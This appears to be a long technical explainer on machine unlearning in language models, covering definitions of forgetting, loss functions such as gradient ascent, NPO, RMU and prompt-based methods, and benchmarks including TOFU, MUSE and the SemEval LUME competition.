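They illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a dataset of many circles and few stars. The forget set contains two circles and one star. After untraining, the model fails on the star but still recognises the two circles, because it learned about circles from the remaining ones. After unlearning, it fails on every circle and star.

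Untraining can therefore mean doing nothing. The effect of an example on the model's own handling of that example is its memorisation score:

Pr[correct | trained with the example] − Pr[correct | trained without it]

Suppose the original model gives Nora's number correctly 95% of the time, and a model trained without her page does so 0.01% of the time. The score is the difference, almost 0.95, so untraining must greatly reduce how often the model gives the number. If the page also says she was born in Duluth, the original model might give her birthplace correctly 95% of the time and the model trained without the page 94%, because other pages also mention it. Untraining would then need to change the birthplace answers very little.

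A test that suits one goal can give misleading results for the other. Membership inference suits untraining because it tests for traces of particular examples. A model could pass that test for every document in a forget set about weapons and still give information about weapons that it learned from other documents. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite experiments with corrupted training data in which methods built for untraining failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples.

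Their definition of unlearning has gaps, which they acknowledge. It may be impossible to list every example of a concept, and general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, have no natural set of examples to leave out. With large pretrained models, researchers often don't know whether the texts in the forget set were in the training data.

The vocabulary is unlikely to settle soon. Yoon and colleagues want to use "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". They want other words, such as "suppression" or "editing", for the goal that Triantafillou and colleagues call "unlearning". But both groups agree that researchers should state in their papers which model they are trying to match.

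### What should the model say instead?

When someone asks the unlearned model for Nora's number, it could refuse, guess, or answer as the reference model would, having never seen her page. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for the last option. Many methods instead choose a behavior in advance, training the model to refuse, to spread its probability evenly over possible answers, or to avoid a list of forbidden ones. Each choice is correct only if the reference model would have behaved that way.

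Cong and colleagues show that suppression involves a dilemma about scope. If the developer forbids only the exact wording, paraphrases get through. If the developer forbids a wider set of answers, some of them may be ones that the retained data support. Let ρ be the probability that the reference model gives to the forbidden set, and α the most that the developer allows. Whenever α is below ρ,

distance from the reference model ≥ ρ − α

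where the distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. Suppose that, to be safe, the company suppresses every answer linking Nora to Duluth and holds it to 5%. If the reference model would give such an answer 80% of the time when asked where she was born, the unlearned model is wrong by at least 75 percentage points.

A reference model can still know some of the content it was retrained without. In experiments on a set of news articles, the original model scored 64.43 for knowledge of the articles to be forgotten, and the reference model, retrained without them, scored 31.70. A simple method that trains the model away from the articles reduced this score to zero, but did the same to the score for material the model was meant to keep.

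Cong and colleagues' method, EASE, estimates how much the forget set raised the probability of each answer and subtracts that amount as the model generates text. They tested it on 232 questions that each asked about one author to forget and one to keep. Overlap with the forgotten answers fell from 0.374 to 0.245, which is below the 0.282 of the retrained model that EASE was supposed to match. The paper's scoring nevertheless counts lower overlap as better. EASE leaves the original parameters unchanged, so it removes nothing from a model that people can download, though it may imitate removal well in a hosted chatbot.

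Models often make up what they don't know, so an unlearned model that copies the reference model may do the same. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, argue that an unlearned model should say that it doesn't know and keep to that answer when asked again. They count invented substitutes and unstable refusals as dishonest. In one example, a model that had unlearned Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, made up a description of the drug. All nine methods they tested fell short in some way.

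Refusals can be misleading too. A model trained by one method to say "I don't know" often did so, but it could still pick many of the right answers in a multiple-choice test. Gu and colleagues also added "I don't know" to the choices, then replaced it with "I like the weather in California". This showed that some damaged models had been choosing the option because of its position, regardless of what it said.

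Yoon and colleagues reply that invented answers are an expected result of missing information and a separate problem from removal. That is consistent, but it would not help a stranger if the model invents a phone number for Nora's shop and the number turns out to be theirs. Refusing to answer is safer in that case, but if the model gives out the number of every other violin shop in Duluth, a refusal about Nora's suggests that she asked for removal. Shumailov and colleagues raise a similar worry about chemistry, where a malicious user can learn from refusals which recipes are worth pursuing.

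Two other proposals try to combine ignorance with a coherent refusal. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) calls this aim "honest ignorance" and trains models that also read images to forget the answer separately from training them to refuse. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a model to lose its confident preference for any answer about the forgotten subject, and use that lack of confidence to trigger a refusal. In both cases, the refusal is honest only if the knowledge is gone, and the refusal cannot show that it is.

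### When suppression is enough

Even Yoon and colleagues, who do not want to call suppression unlearning, accept that it is often sufficient when the goal is only to control what users see. Bogen and colleagues suspect that this is what many people want. They point to a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court told Google to keep certain results out of its European search pages but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. They also suggest that courts and regulators could ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, and whether exposing the content took unusual and deliberate misuse.

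That reasoning works best for a hosted model. For an open-weight model, "nobody can recover it" needs a limit on effort and a baseline for comparison, because anyone can teach a capable model a phone number. The useful test is whether the content is easier to recover from the unlearned model than to teach to a reference model.

| Aim | Standard that fits | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| End the use of someone's data without consent | Match with a model trained without the data | Lucky guesses, and answers learned from other sources |
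| Keep a private detail from strangers | The detail appears no more often than by chance, and attempts to recover it fail | Use of the detail when a user types it in |
| Keep a book's text out of a chatbot's answers | Long passages rarely appear, even when users try to get them | A copy in the parameters |
| Hold no copy of the book | Nobody can extract passages, even with the parameters | Summaries and knowledge of the plot |
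| Prevent help with weapons | Suppression across the whole subject, including material in the prompt | Harmful use of answers that look innocent |
| Undo poisoned training data | Match with a model trained without any poisoned examples, including undiscovered ones | Mistakes that come from the other data |

When the aim requires a reference model that the developer cannot afford, Yoon and colleagues recommend using the best available substitute and stating clearly what it fails to represent. The substitute might be a smaller model retrained without the data, or a copy of the original saved before it was trained on the forget set. Nora's page was in the pretraining data, so the saved copy would also lack everything the model learned afterwards.

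## How do the methods for language models work?

Most unlearning methods for language models fine-tune the finished model, using one loss for the forget set and another for the retain set. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the common pattern as one quantity to minimise:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The developer chooses λ, the weight given to keeping other knowledge relative to forgetting. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) sorts eleven methods into four groups: gradient ascent, preference optimisation, editing of internal representations, and reshaping of the output probabilities. None of the eleven passed all four of the paper's tests, which may be why so many are still in use. Other methods change the prompt instead of the parameters.

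Peng and colleagues tested six methods on Gemma-2B-IT using TOFU, a dataset about 200 fictitious authors. They used each method to make the model unlearn 5% of the authors, including Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. They then asked each resulting version for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on 8 September 1956. Before unlearning, the model correctly named Basil.

### Gradient ascent

Let x be a prompt, y the text that should follow it, and P(y | x) the probability that the model currently gives to y. Ordinary training lowers the loss −log P(y | x). Gradient ascent reverses the sign on the forget set:

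L_GA = average over the forget set of log P(y | x)

Minimising this quantity makes the forget-set text less probable. Each step moves the parameters in the opposite direction from ordinary training on the same text, so the procedure is a rough attempt to reverse the original learning.

The problem is that this loss is a logarithm and has no lower limit. If the model gives Basil's name with probability 0.9, the loss is about −0.1. At a probability of one in a thousand it is about −6.9, and at one in ten billion it is about −23. Nobody asking the question would notice the difference between the last two probabilities, but the loss is still falling, so training continues.

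This gets worse because gradient ascent pushes weakly on a token's score while the model is still likely to produce that token, and almost at full strength once it no longer is. A language model gives every possible token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, the slope of log p with respect to that token's score is 1 − p, which is 0.05 at a probability of 95% and 0.9999 at 0.01%. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for a simple classifier and uses it to explain what it calls catastrophic collapse.

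The extra pushing damages unrelated abilities because the same parameters support everything else the model knows. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on TOFU, general performance quickly fell to zero. The model's answers about the forgotten authors briefly became more like a retrained model's, then less like them as they turned into gibberish. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, the best result came at the sixth training step. A developer could stop training at the best step, but that step varied between cases without a clear pattern.

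After gradient ascent, the model answered the question about Basil with a few broken words and a long run of stray line breaks. It left out his name, but it also failed to produce a coherent sentence.

### Adding a retain term

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GD = L_GA + λ × average over the retain set of [−log P(y | x)]

The first term lowers the probability of the forget-set text, and the second raises the probability of the retain-set text. The second term therefore penalizes a step that removes Basil's name but makes the model get another author's biography wrong.

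KL regularisation uses a different second term, which penalises the model for drifting from its original predictions. Let P₀ be the probabilities given by a frozen copy of the original model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far P has moved from P₀:

D(P₀ ‖ P) = sum over possible next tokens t of P₀(t) × log [P₀(t) / P(t)]

Suppose the original model gives Duluth a 90% chance and St Paul a 10% chance as Nora's birthplace, treating each name as one token. If training shifts the model to 50% for each, the penalty is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If nothing shifts, the penalty is zero. The full loss is:

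L_KL = L_GA + λ × average over the retain set of D(P₀ ‖ P)

Gradient difference trains the model to predict the text of the retain set, while KL regularisation trains it to match the original model's predicted probabilities on that text, including its uncertainty and errors.

Both terms protect only knowledge that the retain set represents well. Ramakrishna and colleagues warn that gradient difference depends on the size of the retain set and can generalise poorly to new examples. Neither term sets a lower bound on the forget loss, so the total loss can keep falling as long as training can make the forgotten text less probable without disrupting the model's performance on the retain set. When Zhang and colleagues added a retain term to gradient ascent, the result on the 1% task again peaked at the sixth step and then declined sharply.

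Still, gradient difference can work well when applied carefully. When asked about Basil, the model that Peng and colleagues trained this way answered fluently with a false name, Muhammad J. Al-Sabah. The winning team in Ramakrishna and colleagues' 2025 competition also used gradient difference. The team trained only small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, and mixed chunks of the forget set with a much larger sample of the retain set.

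### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) puts a lower bound on the forget loss. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains chatbots on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. DPO makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. NPO treats each answer in the forget set as a rejected answer and uses no preferred answers.

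Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its original probability:

r = P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)

The loss is then

L_NPO = average over the forget set of (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Papers on NPO call the frozen original the "reference model", but it is the model before unlearning, not one retrained without the forget set. At the start r is 1. As the answer becomes less probable, r^β approaches zero and so does the loss, which can never go below zero.

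The gradient shows how hard each step pushes. Differentiating log(1 + r^β) gives βr^(β−1) / (1 + r^β) times the gradient of r. Because P₀ is fixed, the gradient of r is r times the gradient of log P(y | x). Multiplying these together with 2/β gives, for each example:

gradient of L_NPO = [2r^β / (1 + r^β)] × gradient of log P(y | x)

The last factor is the gradient ascent step. NPO multiplies it by the weight in brackets, which shrinks as r shrinks. The next table shows this for β = 0.1.

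| Answer's probability, relative to the original | r^β | NPO weight | NPO loss | Gradient ascent weight | Change in gradient ascent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 1 | 13.9 | 1 | 0 |
| One tenth | 0.79 | 0.89 | 11.7 | 1 | −2.3 |
| One ten-billionth | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.9 | 1 | −23.0 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 | −46.1 |

A drop to one ten-billionth is less extreme than it looks, because the probability of a 20-token answer falls that far if each token's probability falls to about 32% of its original value.

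The choice of β strongly affects how quickly the weight falls as the answer becomes less probable. With β = 1, the weight falls to 0.18 by the time the answer has a tenth of its original probability. As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

NPO's updates never stop completely, so it slows the collapse without strictly ruling it out. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simple two-class model whose forget-set examples barely overlap, that gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves it in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 would multiply the distance by 100 under gradient ascent and roughly double it under NPO. A large language model does not meet the conditions of the proof, but in their experiments NPO leveled off where gradient ascent collapsed.

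In practice, developers combine NPO with a retain term. Zhang and colleagues found that, up to a point, this improved forgetting as well as the model's performance on everything else. As they raised the weight on the retain term from 0 to 2, the model's answers about forgotten authors became more like a retrained model's, but at 5 the answers became less similar. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain term preserves sentence patterns while the NPO term removes particular facts.

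The answer about Basil fits that description. After NPO, the model replied in a normal sentence but wrongly gave the author's name as George M. Al-Sabah. The damage was easier to see when Peng and colleagues put a sentence about Basil's French writing in the prompt and asked about it. The model began sensibly, then wrote of "the quality of his Gulf-Fieber". The researchers explain that NPO makes the answer's words less likely in general, even when the prompt supplies them.

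### SimNPO and AltPO

Because NPO measures success against the original model, it can treat a likely answer and a rare one as equally forgotten. Suppose one forget-set answer falls from 90% to 9% and another from 0.1% to 0.01%. Both now have a tenth of their original probability, so NPO gives them the same weight, even though a user would still see the first answer about once in eleven attempts. Fan and colleagues call this reference model bias. They also point out that r is 1 for every example at the start, so NPO begins as plain gradient ascent and can do much of its harm before the examples' weights fall.

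Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the original model from the formula and uses the answer's length instead. With |y| for the number of tokens in the answer, and an optional margin set to zero as they usually do:

L_SimNPO = average over the forget set of (2/β) × log(1 + P(y | x)^(β/|y|))

The weight on the gradient ascent step becomes

(1/|y|) × 2P(y | x)^(β/|y|) / (1 + P(y | x)^(β/|y|))

If the same two answers are each a single token and β = 1, NPO gives both a weight of 0.18. SimNPO gives about 0.17 to the answer that still has a 9% probability and 0.0002 to the other, so nearly all the weight goes to the answer the model is still more likely to produce.

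Dividing by length keeps long answers from dominating, since a long answer adds up contributions from all its tokens. Fan and colleagues argue that long answers are usually easier to unlearn. They checked this on a small GPT-2 model trained on artificial sequences built from ten symbols, where the sequences to forget were either 20 or 5 symbols long. To forget the short sequences as thoroughly as retraining would, NPO had to disturb the model's performance on the retained sequences more than SimNPO did.

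Neither formula tells the model what to answer in place of the forgotten text. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, think this is why NPO often produces nonsense about forgotten subjects. Their method, AltPO, restores the preferred answer that NPO left out of DPO. They ask the original model to rewrite each forget-set answer with different but plausible facts, then train on the pair:

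L_AltPO = average of −(2/β) × log σ(β log r_alt − β log r_forget) + λ × retain loss

Here r_alt is the probability that the current model gives the invented answer, divided by the probability that the original model gives it. r_forget is the same ratio for the true answer, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The loss falls as the invented answer becomes more likely relative to the true one.

An older version uses "I don't know" as the preferred answer to everything. Mekala and colleagues argue that this wording requires larger changes to the parameters because it is so unlike the model's usual answers, and that the training is unstable. Zhang and colleagues found that such models gave this answer to common-sense questions too. Invented answers are closer to what the model would normally write. On the largest of three forget sets, a judge model rated how sensible and consistent with the question the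 answers about forgotten authors were, and scored AltPO's at 0.86 out of 1 and NPO's at 0.20.

The drawback of AltPO is that it deliberately trains the model on falsehoods. To stop the model from settling on one of them, Mekala and colleagues generate several alternative answers to each question, which spreads the probability among them. They suggest that the developer could then filter out low-confidence answers. Training on falsehoods seems harmless for a fictitious author, but with Nora's phone number it brings back the risk of giving out a stranger's number.

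A fixed target can also be a set of probabilities. UNDIAL, which Peng and colleagues tested, takes the original model's scores, subtracts a set amount from those of sensitive tokens, and trains the model to match the result. It treats names and other nouns as the sensitive tokens, according to *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025). Subtracting 10 from a token's score divides its odds by about 22,000. Because the training has a definite end point, it does less damage. Of the six methods, only UNDIAL produced a model that answered correctly when the prompt contained the sentence about Basil, but that model also forgot less thoroughly than the others.

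### Representation misdirection

Gradient ascent and NPO act on the probabilities that come out of the model. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Each layer turns every token of the text into a long list of numbers, and the later layers use these lists to work out what comes next. RMU trains the model to produce the wrong numbers for forget-set text:

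1. Choose a layer, draw a random direction u, and keep both fixed. Choose a length c.
2. For forget-set text, measure how far the layer's activations h(x) are from the target c·u.
3. For retain-set text, measure how far the activations are from h₀(x), the ones that the original model produces.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce both distances.

As a formula:

L_RMU = average over the forget set of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over the retain set of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

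The number α has the same role as λ. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. A token in Basil's biography produces (3, 1), the random direction is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). The forget term is (3 − 6)² + (1 − 8)² = 58, and training reduces it by moving the activations towards (6, 8). If a token in another author's biography has moved from (2, −1) to (2.1, −1), it adds only 0.01 to the average that α multiplies. Both terms are squares, so the loss cannot fall below zero.

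*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why this works. If the steering succeeds, the later layers receive almost the same vector for every token of forget-set text, so they receive little information about its content. The next-token scores become more random, and the model loses confidence and gives wrong or nonsensical answers. The argument assumes that the steering has succeeded and approximates the later layers by a linear function, so it is more useful as an account of the mechanism than as a guarantee that the method will work.

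It also helps explain why the choice of layer matters. Dang and colleagues found that deeper layers are less sensitive to noise, so confusing them takes a larger disturbance. If the activations are already longer than the target length c, training on the forget term fails to converge. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, adjusts the target length to the size of the original activations, so the method works at most layers.

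RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a paper on measuring and removing hazardous knowledge. The paper's first version computed a direction by taking the activations for a prompt telling the model that it was a novice at some subject and subtracting those for a prompt telling it that it was an expert. That version described such a direction as more precise than a generic one, but RMU replaced it with a random vector. The choice of direction can still affect the model's other behavior. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that RMU still unlearned when a vector associated with truthfulness replaced the random one, and that the models then did better on a test of truthful answers.

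Two practical choices in *The WMDP Benchmark* limit what the method can do. First, the retain set was general text from Wikipedia, because text closer to the hazardous subjects could teach the unwanted knowledge back to the model. This leaves harmless knowledge close to those subjects with little protection. Second, to save memory, the training changed only the chosen layer and the two before it, so it did not remove any hazardous knowledge that may have been stored in other layers.

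RMU gave the strangest pair of answers about Basil. When asked for the author's name, the model replied fluently that it was Samina Al-Akhdar, but it replied in nonsense syllables when the prompt contained the correct answer. Peng and colleagues explain that RMU distorts the activations of forgotten text wherever it appears, even when the user supplies it. The question about the name contained only a birthplace and a date, so RMU may have had less to distort.

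### Methods that leave the parameters alone

A developer may have no access to a model's parameters, or may not want to change them for every request. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, propose a method called ICUL that adds examples to the prompt instead. It suits models that sort text into categories. In their illustration, a developer has trained a model on people's financial records, each with a score of positive, neutral or negative, and Alice's record has a positive score. To forget it, the developer puts three things in every prompt:

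1. Alice's record with a different score, chosen at random, such as neutral.
2. A few other records with their correct scores.
3. The record that the user wants scored.

The wrong score makes the model less confident about Alice, ideally no more confident than if it had never trained on her record. The correct examples stop the wrong one from having too much influence, and four or six of them worked better than two. In tests on film reviews, the method did worse if the developer left the true label in place or replaced the forgotten review with an unrelated one.

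ICUL needs less memory than gradient ascent. Pawelczyk and colleagues could run it on Llama 2 7B with a 32-gigabyte graphics card, while gradient ascent needed 80 gigabytes. But the prompt gets longer with every deletion. On a question-answering task, ten deletions reduced accuracy from 72.2% to 60.3%. It is also unclear how the method would work for open-ended writing. The company also has to keep the forgotten records and send them to the model with each request, and Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that someone might extract them from the prompt.

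Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024), in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, replace the written examples with a learned prefix. Models convert each token of a prompt into a vector before processing it. Their method, SPUL, puts 10 to 50 extra vectors in front of the user's text. These vectors do not correspond to any words, and training adjusts them while every parameter of the model stays frozen. Fifty of them contain about 200,000 numbers for Llama 2 7B, compared with its seven billion parameters. The loss has three parts:

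L_SPUL = L_forget + α × L_retain + β × L_KL

The first part trains the model to answer forget-set examples with a generic label, such as "unknown" or "neutral". The second trains it to keep giving the correct label on the retain set. The third is a KL penalty that keeps its predictions on the retain set close to those it makes without the prefix.

SPUL also reduced accuracy on film reviews that resembled the forget set but were not in the training data. Bhaila and colleagues count this as a success because the forgetting generalises. It looks like a fault if the goal is to match a model retrained without the forget set, since that model should still be able to tell praise from criticism in similar reviews.

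Both methods can only suppress. If θ₀ stands for the original parameters, the developer has replaced

answer = f(x; θ₀)

with

answer = f(prefix + x; θ₀)

The parameters are the same in both lines, so they still hold whatever they held about Alice. Without the prefix, the model gives its original answers again, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave the prefix out, just as they can leave out an output filter. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) also objects that ICUL makes the model give wrong answers, which is different from forgetting. Removing the information requires changing the parameters, but changing them does not guarantee removal, because a model can satisfy the NPO loss by making an answer improbable while still storing it.

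Prompt-based methods also seem to work poorly for larger requests. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied ICUL, SPUL, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO to the same small Llama model trained on TOFU. As the forget set grew from 1% to 10% of the authors in the dataset, the two prompt-based methods, ICUL and SPUL, lost almost all resemblance to a retrained model. Pawelczyk and colleagues present ICUL more modestly, as a patch that a company can use until it updates the model or releases a retrained one.

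## Which benchmarks test removal in language models?

A benchmark for unlearning supplies a model, some content for it to forget, and tests to run afterwards. Its designers can invent the content and teach it to the model by fine-tuning, or choose something the model learned in pretraining. With invented content, they know that the model learned it nowhere else, and they can train a reference model without it. Using content from pretraining makes the task closer to Nora's request, but training a reference model without that content would take too much compute.

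### Invented authors

TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), uses invented content. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. The researchers who built it had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, 4,000 pairs in all. In a trial batch of 50 authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". A model might guess such answers without having learned them, so the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from a list of real books.

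TOFU fine-tunes Llama 2 7B and a smaller model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. The task is then to make the model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people, with 40, 200 or 400 questions). For comparison, a reference model is fine-tuned in the same way without those authors.

TOFU's scores come from three measures. The first is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The second is ROUGE-L, which many other benchmarks also use. It finds the longest series of words that the model's answer and the correct answer share in the same order, even if other words come between them. TOFU uses the recall version, which divides the length of that series by the number of words in the correct answer.

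If the correct answer is "The shop's phone number is 555-0142", a model that writes "The shop's phone number is 555-0199" scores 0.83 because it matches five of the six words, even though the number is wrong. Writing only "555-0142" reveals the number but scores 0.17. Averages over many questions can hide such cases. On TOFU, Llama 2 7B scored 0.36 before fine-tuning on data about the benchmark's authors and 0.98 afterward, so a model can score 0.36 without any information about them.

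The third measure, the truth ratio, compares wrong answers with a right one. Fine-tuning makes the exact wording of the training answer especially probable, so Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase of it. They also have GPT-4 write five wrong answers in the same form. For the question of which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, the paraphrase says historical fiction and one of the wrong answers says romance. The ratio is

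R = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(paraphrase | question)^(1/length)

where length is the number of tokens in each answer. If the wrong answers average 0.3 and the paraphrase gets 0.6, R is 0.5, and the model evidently prefers the truth. A model that has never read about Montenegro has less reason to prefer either, so its ratio should usually be nearer 1. The measure can therefore detect knowledge in a model that no longer states the right answer.

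To check what the model has kept, Maini and colleagues ask about the remaining invented authors, about real authors, and about general facts such as capital cities. They compute all three measures on each of these sets, converting the truth ratio to 1 − R, or to zero if R is above 1, so that higher is better. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results:

model utility = 9 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₉)

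Model utility is a harmonic mean, so it falls steeply when one score is low. If eight of the scores are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the model utility is 0.45. A method that ruins one kind of knowledge therefore can't make up for it by doing well on the rest.

### Reading a forget quality score

Forget quality, TOFU's main score for forgetting, measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the reference model. The calculation has three steps:

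1. Compute the truth ratio of every question in the forget set, once with each model.
2. For every possible value, find the share of questions whose ratio is below it, and take the largest difference, D, between the two models' shares.
3. Apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which gives the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

That probability, the p-value, is the forget quality. With n questions, the formula in Maini and colleagues' appendix simplifies to roughly

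p = 2e^(−nD²)

A low value is strong evidence that the models differ, but the test can miss a large difference if it uses few questions, so a high value means only that it found none. The next table gives the formula's result for each of the three versions of the task.

| Authors to forget | Questions | Forget quality when D is 0.2 | Smallest D that gives a p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
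| 5% | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

Scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable, because the same gap between two models looks like good forgetting in the smallest version and complete failure in the largest.

Differences between high forget-quality scores also mean little. Maini and colleagues compared three reference models in pairs, trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the authors, using questions that neither model in the pair had seen. The scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, although there was nothing to unlearn. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for a new method when forgetting 1% of the authors, and describes this as close to the upper bound of 1. That is a clear advance on the four simple methods in the original paper, none of which reached 0.05 on that task, but it would not be evidence that the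 new method forgets better than one that scores 0.77.

A broken model can also score well on forget quality. If it produces gibberish, it may assign similarly tiny probabilities to right and wrong answers, and its truth ratios can then resemble those of the reference model. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use model utility to detect it. In their tests on the larger forget sets, the models with high forget quality had become unusable.

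TOFU also simplifies the task. The model learns about the authors during a short round of fine-tuning, each fact comes from a known source, and the benchmark supplies both the forget set and the retain set. A company that receives a request like Nora's would first have to find the relevant pages. In TOFU, the model must forget everything about a person. Maini and colleagues left requests to forget a single fact, like Nora's, for later work.

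### Whole texts and traces of membership

Question-and-answer pairs are a poor substitute for a novel or a newspaper archive. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built a benchmark from longer texts and chose six criteria for it. Three reflect what the owner of the data would want:

- The model does not repeat passages word for word.
- It cannot answer questions about their content.
- Nobody can tell that it was trained on them.

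The other three matter to the developer. The model should keep the rest of its knowledge, and the method should work on large forget sets and across repeated removal requests.

One forget set is BBC news articles published after August 2023, and the other is the Harry Potter books. Lee and colleagues started from models that had seen neither, using Llama 2 7B for the news and ICLM-7B for the books. They fine-tuned each on both its forget set and its retain set to make the original model, and on the retain set alone to make the reference model. The retain set for the news is other BBC articles. For Harry Potter, it is text from a fan wiki, so even the reference model can answer some questions about the plot.

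One test measures repetition by giving the model the opening of a passage and using ROUGE-L to compare its continuation with the original. Another tests knowledge by applying the same measure to the model's answers to questions that GPT-4 wrote about the texts.

For the third criterion they use membership inference, with a test that depends on how probable the model finds the least expected tokens in a passage. They run it on the forget set and on similar passages that the model has never seen. The result is an AUC, which describes how well the test separates the two groups. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, while 0 and 1 both mean perfect separation, in opposite directions. In MUSE, an AUC near 0 means that the forget set still looks unusually familiar to the model, and an AUC near 1 means that it looks unusually strange. The score compares this with the reference model:

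PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference model) / AUC of reference model

On the news articles, the reference model's AUC was 0.47. The original model's PrivLeak was −99.8%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.001. Gradient difference raised PrivLeak to 108.1% and the AUC to about 0.98. The test could still pick out the forgotten articles almost as reliably as before, because the method had made them look less familiar than articles the model was never trained on.

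| Model, on news articles | Repeats text | Answers questions | PrivLeak | Answers about retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |

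The results justify testing repetition and knowledge separately. NPO combined with training on the retain set almost stopped the model from repeating articles, but the model still answered questions about them much better than the reference model did. That outcome might satisfy a publisher but not a person named in the articles.

Lee and colleagues report that only one of the eight methods they tested avoided severe privacy leakage. The exception seems to be gradient ascent on the news articles, whose PrivLeak score came very close to their tolerance of 5% in either direction. But that model scored zero on everything else, including questions about the material it was supposed to keep. On the Harry Potter books, the same method's PrivLeak was −25.0%. So no method in the study both protected privacy and left a usable model.

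MUSE measures utility only on the retain set, so its score does not show whether the model can still do arithmetic or write a letter. It also does not test whether content survives in the model's activations, a limitation that Lee and colleagues acknowledge. On the two remaining criteria, they found that utility fell as the forget set grew and as unlearning requests accumulated.

### A competition with hidden data

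Researchers who test their own methods can adjust them until the published questions give good results. SemEval-2025 Task 4, "Unlearning sensitive content from Large Language Models", was a competition designed to prevent this. Ramakrishna and colleagues, who organised it, built a benchmark called LUME with three kinds of document:

1. Short stories of 150 to 200 words, which a language model wrote. There are 393, of which 199 are for forgetting.
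2. Biographies of invented people, with a birthday, phone number, email address, home address and US Social Security number. There are 405, of which 203 are for forgetting. The Social Security numbers all begin with 9, which no real one does.
3. Real biographies from Wikipedia. There are 589, of which 295 are for forgetting.

That makes 1,387 documents, 697 to forget and 690 to keep. Ramakrishna and colleagues chose invented stories because a model may also have learned about a famous novel from Wikipedia or social media. The Wikipedia biographies came from the published pretraining data of OLMo, an open-weight model. The organisers then fine-tuned two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, to memorise all three kinds of document.

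Hiding the test data is difficult in unlearning because a method needs the content it is supposed to remove as input. A team that received the hidden documents could have cheated by training the published OLMo model on the retain set alone. The organisers therefore asked for code instead of finished models. Teams developed their code on public documents, and the organisers ran it on hidden ones with a time limit. Twenty-four teams made more than 100 submissions.

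Each kind of document had two tests. In one, the model had to continue a partial document, and the organisers measured the overlap with ROUGE-L. In the other, it had to answer a question exactly. They ran both tests on the forget set, where a low result is good, and on the retain set, where a high result is good. They then reversed the forget set results and took the harmonic mean of all twelve results, which they called the task aggregate.

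They also ran a membership test on the Wikipedia biographies and turned its AUC into a score that is 1 when the test does no better than guessing:

membership score = 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

The last part was accuracy on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. The final score was the ordinary average of the three:

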